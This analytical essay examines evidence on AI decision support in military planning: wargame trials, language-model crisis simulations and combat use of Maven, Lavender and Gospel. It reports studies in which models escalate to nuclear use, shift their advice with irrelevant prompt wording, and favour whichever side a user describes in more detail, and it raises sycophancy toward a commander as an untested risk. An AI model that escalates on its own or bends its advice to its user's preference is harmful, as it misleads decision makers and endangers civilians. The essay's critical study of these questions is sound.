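In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added the supporting forces. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes an officer whose team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task at the start and, a week later, finished five or six in that time with the tool, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysts were still working on the data but that early trends showed a significant gain in speed.

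In another DASH in July, organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, and researchers analysed the operators' workload. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that a well-designed tool can free up operators' attention, but gives no figures for workload or for the share of viable plans. Repeating the 97 per cent result under changing rules would have been stronger evidence than the original.

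The US Army's staff college ran a direct comparison, described in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A group of 14 students analysed a mission in about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, or four person-hours, including an hour to set the agents up. The experimenters rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent if they ignored slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. They found the AI's statements of the problem and the mission clearer than those of the 14 students.

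The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments, because nobody had told the agents to write them. A commander needs these assessments to decide which risks to accept. The experimenters could compare the AI briefing with a complete human one, but a real headquarters that replaced 14 planners with two would have no such briefing and 12 fewer officers who had spent the morning thinking about the mission.

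In a separate wargame at the same college, a language model judged the outcome of each move. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when the staff described their own side's actions in great detail, the model's rulings consistently favoured that side, and that shorter prompts produced more realistic results. In one turn, the model ruled that three friendly companies had kept 75 per cent of their strength while reducing more than five enemy companies to 40 per cent. The staff thought this far too optimistic. According to its explanation, the model had counted the full effect of artillery and air support. The staff then realised they had assumed, without discussing it, that this support would do little. When they reran the turn with weak support, friendly strength fell to 55 per cent.

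The model had usefully exposed a hidden assumption. The rerun shows that it applied the tables in its manuals consistently, but not that its logic was sound, as the experimenters conclude. The method is also circular, because the staff relied on their sense of realism to decide which prompts worked better, then found in this turn that the same sense had misled them.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI more selectively during a large training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a planner who talked through a defence at a map for 20 minutes. Half an hour later, software had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say this is faster than most brigades manage, but no second brigade did the same job without AI.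 People devised every course of action. The AI's drafts contained wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and the section chiefs caught these errors. They knew what the plan was supposed to contain because their own colleagues had made it, whereas a battle manager looking at the first of 300 machine-made plans would not.

Most other published trials report speed or address a different question. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says COA-GPT, a plan-drafting system that Army researchers introduced in 2024, could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but leaves its effect on the work of planning staffs to future study. *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) relays a claim from Xi'an Technological University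 that software generated 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take commanders 48 hours, but the comparison doesn't establish how many of the scenarios were useful. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held its first AI-enabled wargame in November 2025 to test whether people and AI could work together in one, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Dstl (2026), Britain's defence laboratory, describes a trial that did examine decisions. Participants read choices attributed to a lead medic but made by an AI that either shared or didn't share their way of deciding, then said whether they would delegate to the medic. The trial measured trust, which doesn't establish whether the medic's decisions were right.

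### A tougher test

Exercises are good for measuring how quickly a staff works, whether its plans break known limits and how tired its members get. The DASH organisers in Las Vegas also created real time pressure, which many laboratory experiments failed to do. But they could not reproduce the consequences of a real decision, and an operator who approved a bad plan only lost points.

The information was also unusually reliable. People and software worked from the same verified tables, whereas a real enemy would set out decoys, send false radio messages and jam the network. The captains at Fort Polk warn that their tools, which ran in a connected, unclassified setting, might not work at all under attack.

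The results largely leave out moral choices. Colonel Jonathan Zall, one of the officers behind DASH, said AI would free people for decisions that need "moral judgement" (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*). Battle managers weigh risk to civilians when choosing a weapon, but the Air Force has published no score for how well people or software handled that risk.

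The Air Force could learn much more from the same two weeks. Judges could mark the plans without knowing who or what wrote them, and the organisers could publish the results for every tool and every crew, including crews that used the tools. A live opponent could feed the planners false reports while they worked, then fight against the plans that passed. The right answer to some of the problems should be to hold fire, because a tool that always returns 300 ways to attack would get those wrong.

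## Simulated crises played by language models

The exercises in Las Vegas scored plans for a war already under way. Since 2024, researchers have also tested what language models do earlier in a conflict, when a government has to decide whether to threaten, attack or back down. Even if people keep control of nuclear weapons, a model could shape the options they see.

Researchers tell a model that it leads or advises a country, describe a crisis, and supply a list of moves, which may range from talks to nuclear attack. The model picks a move and usually gives its reasons. The simplest tests end there. In longer games, software works out the consequences, models choose moves for the other countries, and the next turn begins. Researchers then measure how far each model escalates, for example by scoring peace talks at −2 and a nuclear strike at 60. They can give the same model the same crisis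 hundreds of times and change one sentence, which they can't do with real government leaders.

### The first studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 moves, and the simulations started either at peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that makes a model less harmful, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models showed some escalation, often with little warning, and most escalated even from the peaceful start. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One limit of the design is that the same model played every country, so a model that tended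 to answer an arms build-up with another would have faced seven countries with the same tendency.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, during which an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams in 80 games per set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models resembled the experts less, although "about as often" means only that any difference was too small to detect with 48 human teams.

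All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon handle targeting. One instruction from the president told players to protect American troops first, then the carrier group, and third to avoid escalating the crisis. Adding it made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given the first priority more weight than the third, but a president who wrote that order would probably have expected it to calm the crisis.

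### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The two sides in each game were invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions. The announcement could be a bluff. Nuclear moves carried a small risk of an accident that made them more escalatory than the model had chosen.

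The table counts wins against other models. The last two columns cover all 14 times each model played a side, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
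| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser nuclear moves. The models could also choose among eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none did. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

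GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it rarely went beyond nuclear posturing, and its rivals learned that they could take territory safely. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure. If he is right, an officer who mentions a deadline in a prompt could get more aggressive advice. But the games with deadlines also involved different crises, such as a threat to the regime's survival or the fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that higher stakes may explain part of the change. The deadline also made a loss final within the scenario without reducing the model's time to think, whereas a hurried officer also loses the chance to check.

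### The same question, asked again

Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording the description of a military crisis, or running it again unchanged, could change a model's decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, measured this instability on a much larger scale. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by specialists. Filling in different countries and extra sentences turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

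In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of prompts. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because an adviser who gave the usual answer to each question 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row on only 44 per cent of questions. It is more serious that on 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended using or threatening nuclear force in some runs and neither in others.

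A staff could reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but that would not make the answers better. Asking the model five times and comparing the answers is more useful, because if they differ, the staff knows the recommendation is fragile. Agreement is weaker evidence that a recommendation is sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

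Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the right advice may differ too. Adding sentences to the prompt that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the idea of a nuclear strike had smaller effects, of at most about 8 percentage points.

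Language can matter far more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last turn of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians. Launching guaranteed victory, but a side already well ahead would win without it. For three of the models, the table gives the share of 30 runs in which each recommended a launch.

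| Position of the nuclear-armed side | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English / Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English / Japanese | GPT-5.2, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Level | 93% / 17% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning | 40% / 0% | 53% / 13% | 100% / 97% |

In a further test with the winning side, Touchent added a sentence telling Claude Sonnet to write its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the sentence asked for Japanese instead and the rest of the prompt stayed in English, the rate was 37 per cent. Few officers would expect an instruction about the language of the analysis to change advice about a nuclear strike.

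Claude's Japanese reasoning often raised moral costs that the prompt didn't mention. In the English runs on the winning side, the model launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bomb shaped these associations, which is plausible but untested. The game was also extreme, designed to give the model no reasons to hold back except those it came up with itself.

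Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest models in these studies. Developers have since released stronger ones, but there appears to be no comparable published test of them. The rates above therefore describe particular older versions. Anyone using a model that hasn't been tested needs to repeat and reword the question.

### A model as adviser

These models are harder for a commander to correct for than an adviser who is always too aggressive, because they lean toward force in some cases and restraint in others. In the nuclear benchmark they threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model, but in 99 per cent of answers they advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most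 successful hawk in Payne's open-ended games, while ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* reported that Claude often chose peace over victory in the board game Diplomacy.

The lean can even reverse between two sets of questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 66,473 questions built from 400 scenarios. The models generally advised the United States and Britain to escalate more than China and Russia. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* adds France to the countries that received more escalatory advice. In the later nuclear benchmark, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any country. The models and the available moves had both changed, so a staff that expected hawkish advice for Washington based on the first benchmark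 would have been wrong about the second.

Restraint can be bad advice too. GPT-5.2 lost Payne's open-ended games partly because it kept predicting that its opponents would hold back, and it stayed cautious as its position got worse. A model like that might advise a commander not to reinforce a garrison because doing so looked provocative. Political leaders should decide whether to take that risk, but they would be relying on an overly optimistic forecast.

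Another danger is that a model will agree with whoever is asking. None of the studies tested this by comparing a neutral question with one from a user who had already stated a preference. The closest evidence is indirect, such as the staff-college wargame in which a model's rulings favoured the side that officers had described in more detail. Researchers could test for the problem cheaply by giving a model the same crisis three times, from a commander who wants to strike, one who wants to wait and one who gives no view. If the recommendation changed to match the commander's preference, the model's agreement would be worthless as a second opinion.

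### A model as the enemy

An unpredictable simulated enemy can be useful in training, but a staff preparing for a real opponent needs the model to act as that opponent would, not just follow its own tendencies.

Early evidence that language models can play different kinds of people was poor. Lamparth and colleagues gave their simulated players different backgrounds and found no significant difference in play even between "pacifists" and "aggressive sociopaths". The players also hardly argued, and Lamparth and colleagues call their discussions a "farcical harmony". The newer models Payne tested adapted more to the leaders they were playing, and Gemini cited its assigned reputation for unpredictability as an asset. But each model kept a recognisable style whichever country it led, so an officer who practised against GPT-5.2 might learn to beat that model rather than the leader it was playing.

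Models draw on what they know about real countries. In a small sample of answers from the nuclear benchmark, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Using such knowledge is better than simulating a generic enemy, but a published policy is also what a government wants others to believe, and the model has no special knowledge of what China's leaders would do if they were losing.

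Payne also recorded how well the models forecast each other's moves. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, but it misjudged the decisive move in a game it was winning. One turn before the end, it forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened all-out nuclear attack, several steps higher, and won. Claude had noted that desperation might make its opponent bolder, but its forecast was still too mild. A commander using such forecasts would have found them good for most of the crisis but wrong at the end.

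### How far the rules and prompts decide the result

Critics of the alarming results argue that researchers design simulations that elicit the behaviour they report. The rules of Payne's game support this argument. The side that chose the more escalatory move generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. Conceding meant losing territory to almost any opponent, so the models' refusal to concede may show that they understood the game. In some scenarios, a player was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

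The list of available moves also affects what models recommend. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force for the United States and Britain more than half the time when the only other option was not to use it. When the list also included threatening force, it mostly chose that. Even longer lists leave out options. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their nuclear questions with "none of the above" added, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Many of the alternatives the models wrote combined listed options or attached conditions to them. The original list did not include asking for more information or consulting an ally, which are often the first things a sensible adviser would suggest.

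Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), using one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs for each change. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before moving cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear moves. Turning the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

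Their experiment shows that the early results were not fixed properties of language models, but it is weaker support for relying on the models' advice. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt cut escalation by more than half, so an equally short addition might raise it, perhaps without the user meaning to. The game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that never escalates scores well even if its neighbour takes half its territory. Someone still has to decide how much escalation is right, and choosing a prompt that reduces it means making that decision in advance.

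People escalate in wargames too. In Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game held in 1983, human players escalated a war in Europe to a large nuclear exchange. A frightening result from a model alone therefore does not show that people would do better. But Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery which found that older computer models escalated more than human players. Of the studies of language models described here, only Lamparth's put people and models through the same crisis, and it found that they agreed in some ways and differed in others. Payne had no human players, so the 20 games with nuclear use cannot be compared with a human rate. The nuclear benchmark also did not measure how often a human expert would change an answer when asked the same question five times.

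### Testing a simulation that has no answer key

These findings apply mainly to advice about what a commander should do, and much less to whether a model can sift intelligence. If a model summarises 200 reports and leaves out the one that mentions children in the school, a person can find the omission by checking the reports. Advice to threaten rather than wait can't be checked this way, because two well-informed people can disagree about which is better. A model might therefore be excellent at finding reports but unreliable at weighing a garrison against the risk of a wider war. The two jobs overlap when a summary frames the choice, for instance by calling a troop movement "preparation for attack".

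*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is not yet a method to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory military decisions. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends routine testing before governments deploy models for such work. Which tests are useful depends on what the staff wants from the simulation.

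A model used for advice must first give the same recommendation when testers change things that ought not to matter, such as the order of a list or the language in which they request notes. Testers should also give the same crises to experienced officers and diplomats, more than once, to learn how often they disagree with one another and how often they change their own answers. A model that matches them gives conventional advice, which may still be bad. Testers also need to examine the whole system that the staff will use, since Jensen and colleagues warn that added documents, tools and instructions can change a model's behaviour.

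A simulated enemy must meet a harder test, because its moves are meant to predict what real people will do. Famous crises such as the Cuban crisis of 1962 make a poor test, since the model's training data includes how they ended. Researchers would have to record the model's forecasts before events happen and score them afterwards. If it gave a 20 per cent chance of attack in each of 50 crises, about 10 attacks should follow if the forecasts are accurate, though chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15. It could take decades for 50 serious crises to occur. Smaller moves, such as sending a patrol ship or recalling an ambassador, happen often enough to score forecasts within a year or two. But a model that forecasts these moves well may still fail to forecast a nuclear threat, as Payne's games suggest.

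## What wartime use has shown

In combat, the enemy hides, records go out of date, and a decision support system's mistakes can kill people. The US military has used these systems in combat since 2017 but keeps most of the results secret. The public evidence consists of official statements, leaks from people who took part, and analysis by outsiders such as journalists and casualty monitors. Officials can see the military's records and choose what to release. People who leak have usually seen only one part of an operation. Outsiders can count strikes and deaths but seldom know what was on an officer's screen.

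### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). On 8 April, the White House gave an official count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total for one month, but the official period is safer to use.

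A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long anyone spent considering each target. With 50 reviewers on duty at all times, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Planners can also study an airfield or a missile factory for months before a war and schedule the attack for the first night. Officials do not appear to have published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so the 86-second average is not evidence that approval was either careless or careful.

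The pace of strikes also fell. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 targets on 11 March. Over the remaining 26 days, forces struck about one target every five minutes. The software had presumably not slowed, so something else must have limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting.

Officials give AI much of the credit. In the same statement, reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, though he named no system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven gave commanders one display where they would otherwise consult eight or nine systems. Harper reports that in September Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike the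 13,000 targets. Outsiders have little evidence to check these claims against. Even CSET, which has studied Maven closely, relies on media reports for information about Maven's role in Iran.

One of the more persuasive official claims is that AI helps protect aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving Air Force officer, cites this as a benefit separate from faster targeting. A crew that learns of a missile battery sooner has more time to decide what to do about it.

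Cooper said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and other commanders made the same point in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That may be true, but Cooper didn't say how often those people had refused a target. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, which draws on hundreds of interviews, includes a less reassuring account. According to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), one officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting a conclusion is not necessarily approving a strike, and one officer's habits may not be typical.

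### Whether the speed brought success

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but don't determine whether striking more of them will win the war.

The course of the war gives this argument some support. On 11 March, when American forces had struck 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly told the news site Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". They then struck about 7,500 more in less than four weeks. In July, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to sources who spoke to Axios. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

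General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the war began and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. Cooper later said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Iran may have been saving some of its missiles, but fewer attacks on bases are still a gain. Speed probably contributed to the decline, because mobile launchers don't stay in one place for long.

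Feldstein and Cooper could both be right, since a campaign can achieve a limited military aim without making the enemy stop fighting. Leaders made this mistake long before AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets with remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. Software may make it easier to find more targets, so a headquarters can keep raising its count after the strikes have stopped changing the enemy's behaviour. A ranked list will always put some target first, even if none is worth striking, so someone above the targeting cell has to decide whether to continue.

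### How 20 people came to equal 2,000

The best-known evidence that Maven saves labour comes from exercises, not combat. The finding was that about 20 people could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history. Probasco and a research team interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The exercises began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

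The comparison concerns efficiency, which the corps' commander also used to judge the project's progress. A team could match the 2003 cell's output and still make more mistakes. Identifying targets is also easier in practice than in war, because civilians do not move into practice targets overnight.

The two headcounts may also cover different work. The 2003 figure seems to include supporting staff, while the Maven figure covers only the targeting cell. At least 21 companies helped to build the software, and other people labelled its training images. The cell probably needs far fewer people, but some of the work has moved to people outside it.

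Later accounts have enlarged the claim. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the mapping agency NGA, said the small team had exceeded the 2003 cell. It also reports him as saying that Maven could already make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, which Probasco had described as a hope of army leaders. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but her comparison shows that cut in staff. By contrast, the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

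### Ukraine's camouflage and jamming

The corps began using Maven in a real war in 2022, when it started passing Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets. Kraus reports that Manson's sources put the number at 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These figures count locations passed on, so they don't show how many were real targets or how many Ukraine hit. Ukraine also has its own systems, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield reports and recommend actions.

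Both armies there work hard to defeat each other's sensors. According to Airwars, snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven. A commander who knows this has a reason to slow down and ask for a second look before firing a scarce missile at what may be a wooden decoy.

Jamming can make that second look impossible. If an enemy cuts the link to a drone, its operator loses the live video and may have to decide from old images. Satellites are harder to jam, and Maven's developers had begun training models on satellite photographs before the invasion, but most can observe a given place only when they pass over it. Jamming also gives armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator, which would remove the last human check when the information is worst.

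### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly recommends buildings and other sites. The Israeli military publicly acknowledges using it, according to All Israel News. In an interview quoted in Forever Wars' *The Future of Warfare Is Happening In Gaza*, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 11-day war of 2021 the machine produced 100 in one day. Kochavi was comparing slow years with a day of war, so the software cannot account for the whole difference.

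Lavender lists people, and most public knowledge of it comes from leaks. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by intelligence officers. According to a summary by the Lieber Institute at West Point, Lavender made at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

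One officer told the two outlets that he spent about 20 seconds checking each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the reports, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The denial and the leak do not fully contradict each other, because the rules don't show how long officers spent on each check, and the officer who spent 20 seconds may not have been typical.

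Later reporting put more weight on the civilian casualties commanders had decided to accept. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. People familiar with the military's practices said it had greatly increased the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Some argued that automation had enabled this by making it easy to produce many targets quickly, including low-level militants. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigation also revealed that senior officers disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

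Citing that investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the account of officers checking each target in seconds "likely incorrect" and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Their reading is plausible, but it appears in a footnote that doesn't set out the evidence, so it doesn't refute the account. Both could be true, since commanders may have accepted a high error rate and officers may also have checked quickly.

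The choice of error rate probably mattered more than the time spent on review. If commanders accept a list in which one name in ten is wrong, a reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man will approve nearly all the men listed by mistake. More time would help only if the reviewer also had better evidence and permission to reject names based on it.

The error rate also does not count the other people in the building. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, the sources said that the military deliberately attacked alleged militants in their homes with unguided bombs. According to an earlier leak quoted by Common Dreams, the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a senior official had risen from dozens to hundreds. Software that identified every militant correctly would not have prevented those deaths. On these accounts,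 commanders with more than 20 seconds to decide made much of the judgment about who could be killed before the reviewer saw a name.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI often say that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) tests this claim against records from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The analysis, a joint project of The Intercept and the casualty monitor Airwars, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

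| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from deadlier strikes. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence, because it compares roughly nine strikes with a little over 30 and could easily be chance.

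The rules for strikes also changed. American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without new software. Shabibi acknowledges them and says other factors contributed to the rise.

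Later years suggest that the number of strikes depends more on policy than on software. According to Common Dreams, the journalist Dave DeCamp counted 48 airstrikes in Somalia in President Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone and 51 in President Biden's four years. After Trump returned to office, there were 96 in less than a year. Maven spread through the US military under Biden, yet strikes in Somalia fell to about 13 a year.

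The date Maven arrived is also a poor guide to when troops used it. Kraus writes that special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Maven therefore probably played no part in some of the strikes in the "after" column.

The death counts are uncertain too. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. But the command's internal documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. Outside counts can be too high. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' figures for 2023 may attribute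 other forces' strikes to the United States.

The Somali figures therefore show how little support there is for the claim that Maven reduced harm to civilians, though they don't show that it increased harm. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A fair test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified, at least for Iraq and Syria.

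### Armies count strikes, not mistakes

Armies publish how many targets they strike, but almost never how many were wrong or how often reviewers rejected a target. Suppose two headquarters each strike 1,000 targets in a day. At the first, software nominates 1,300 targets, reviewers reject 300, and 40 of those struck turn out to be wrong. At the second, software nominates 1,000, reviewers approve them all, and 200 turn out to be wrong. Both headquarters can truthfully report that they struck 1,000 targets and that a person decided on each one.

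Publishing rejection rates would help, but a rate near zero could mean either that the software is excellent or that reviewers are inattentive. The only way to find out is to check the strikes themselves. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine decides.

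The few known error rates come mostly from leaks about older systems. One is Lavender's 10 per cent. Manson reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures are for detections, many of which people would have discarded, so they don't measure the share of strikes that went wrong.

A correct detection can also lead to a disputed killing. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The detection would count as a success in a test of the detector because there was a vehicle.

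In some cases the military says it can't tell whether AI was involved. After American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped find targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described.

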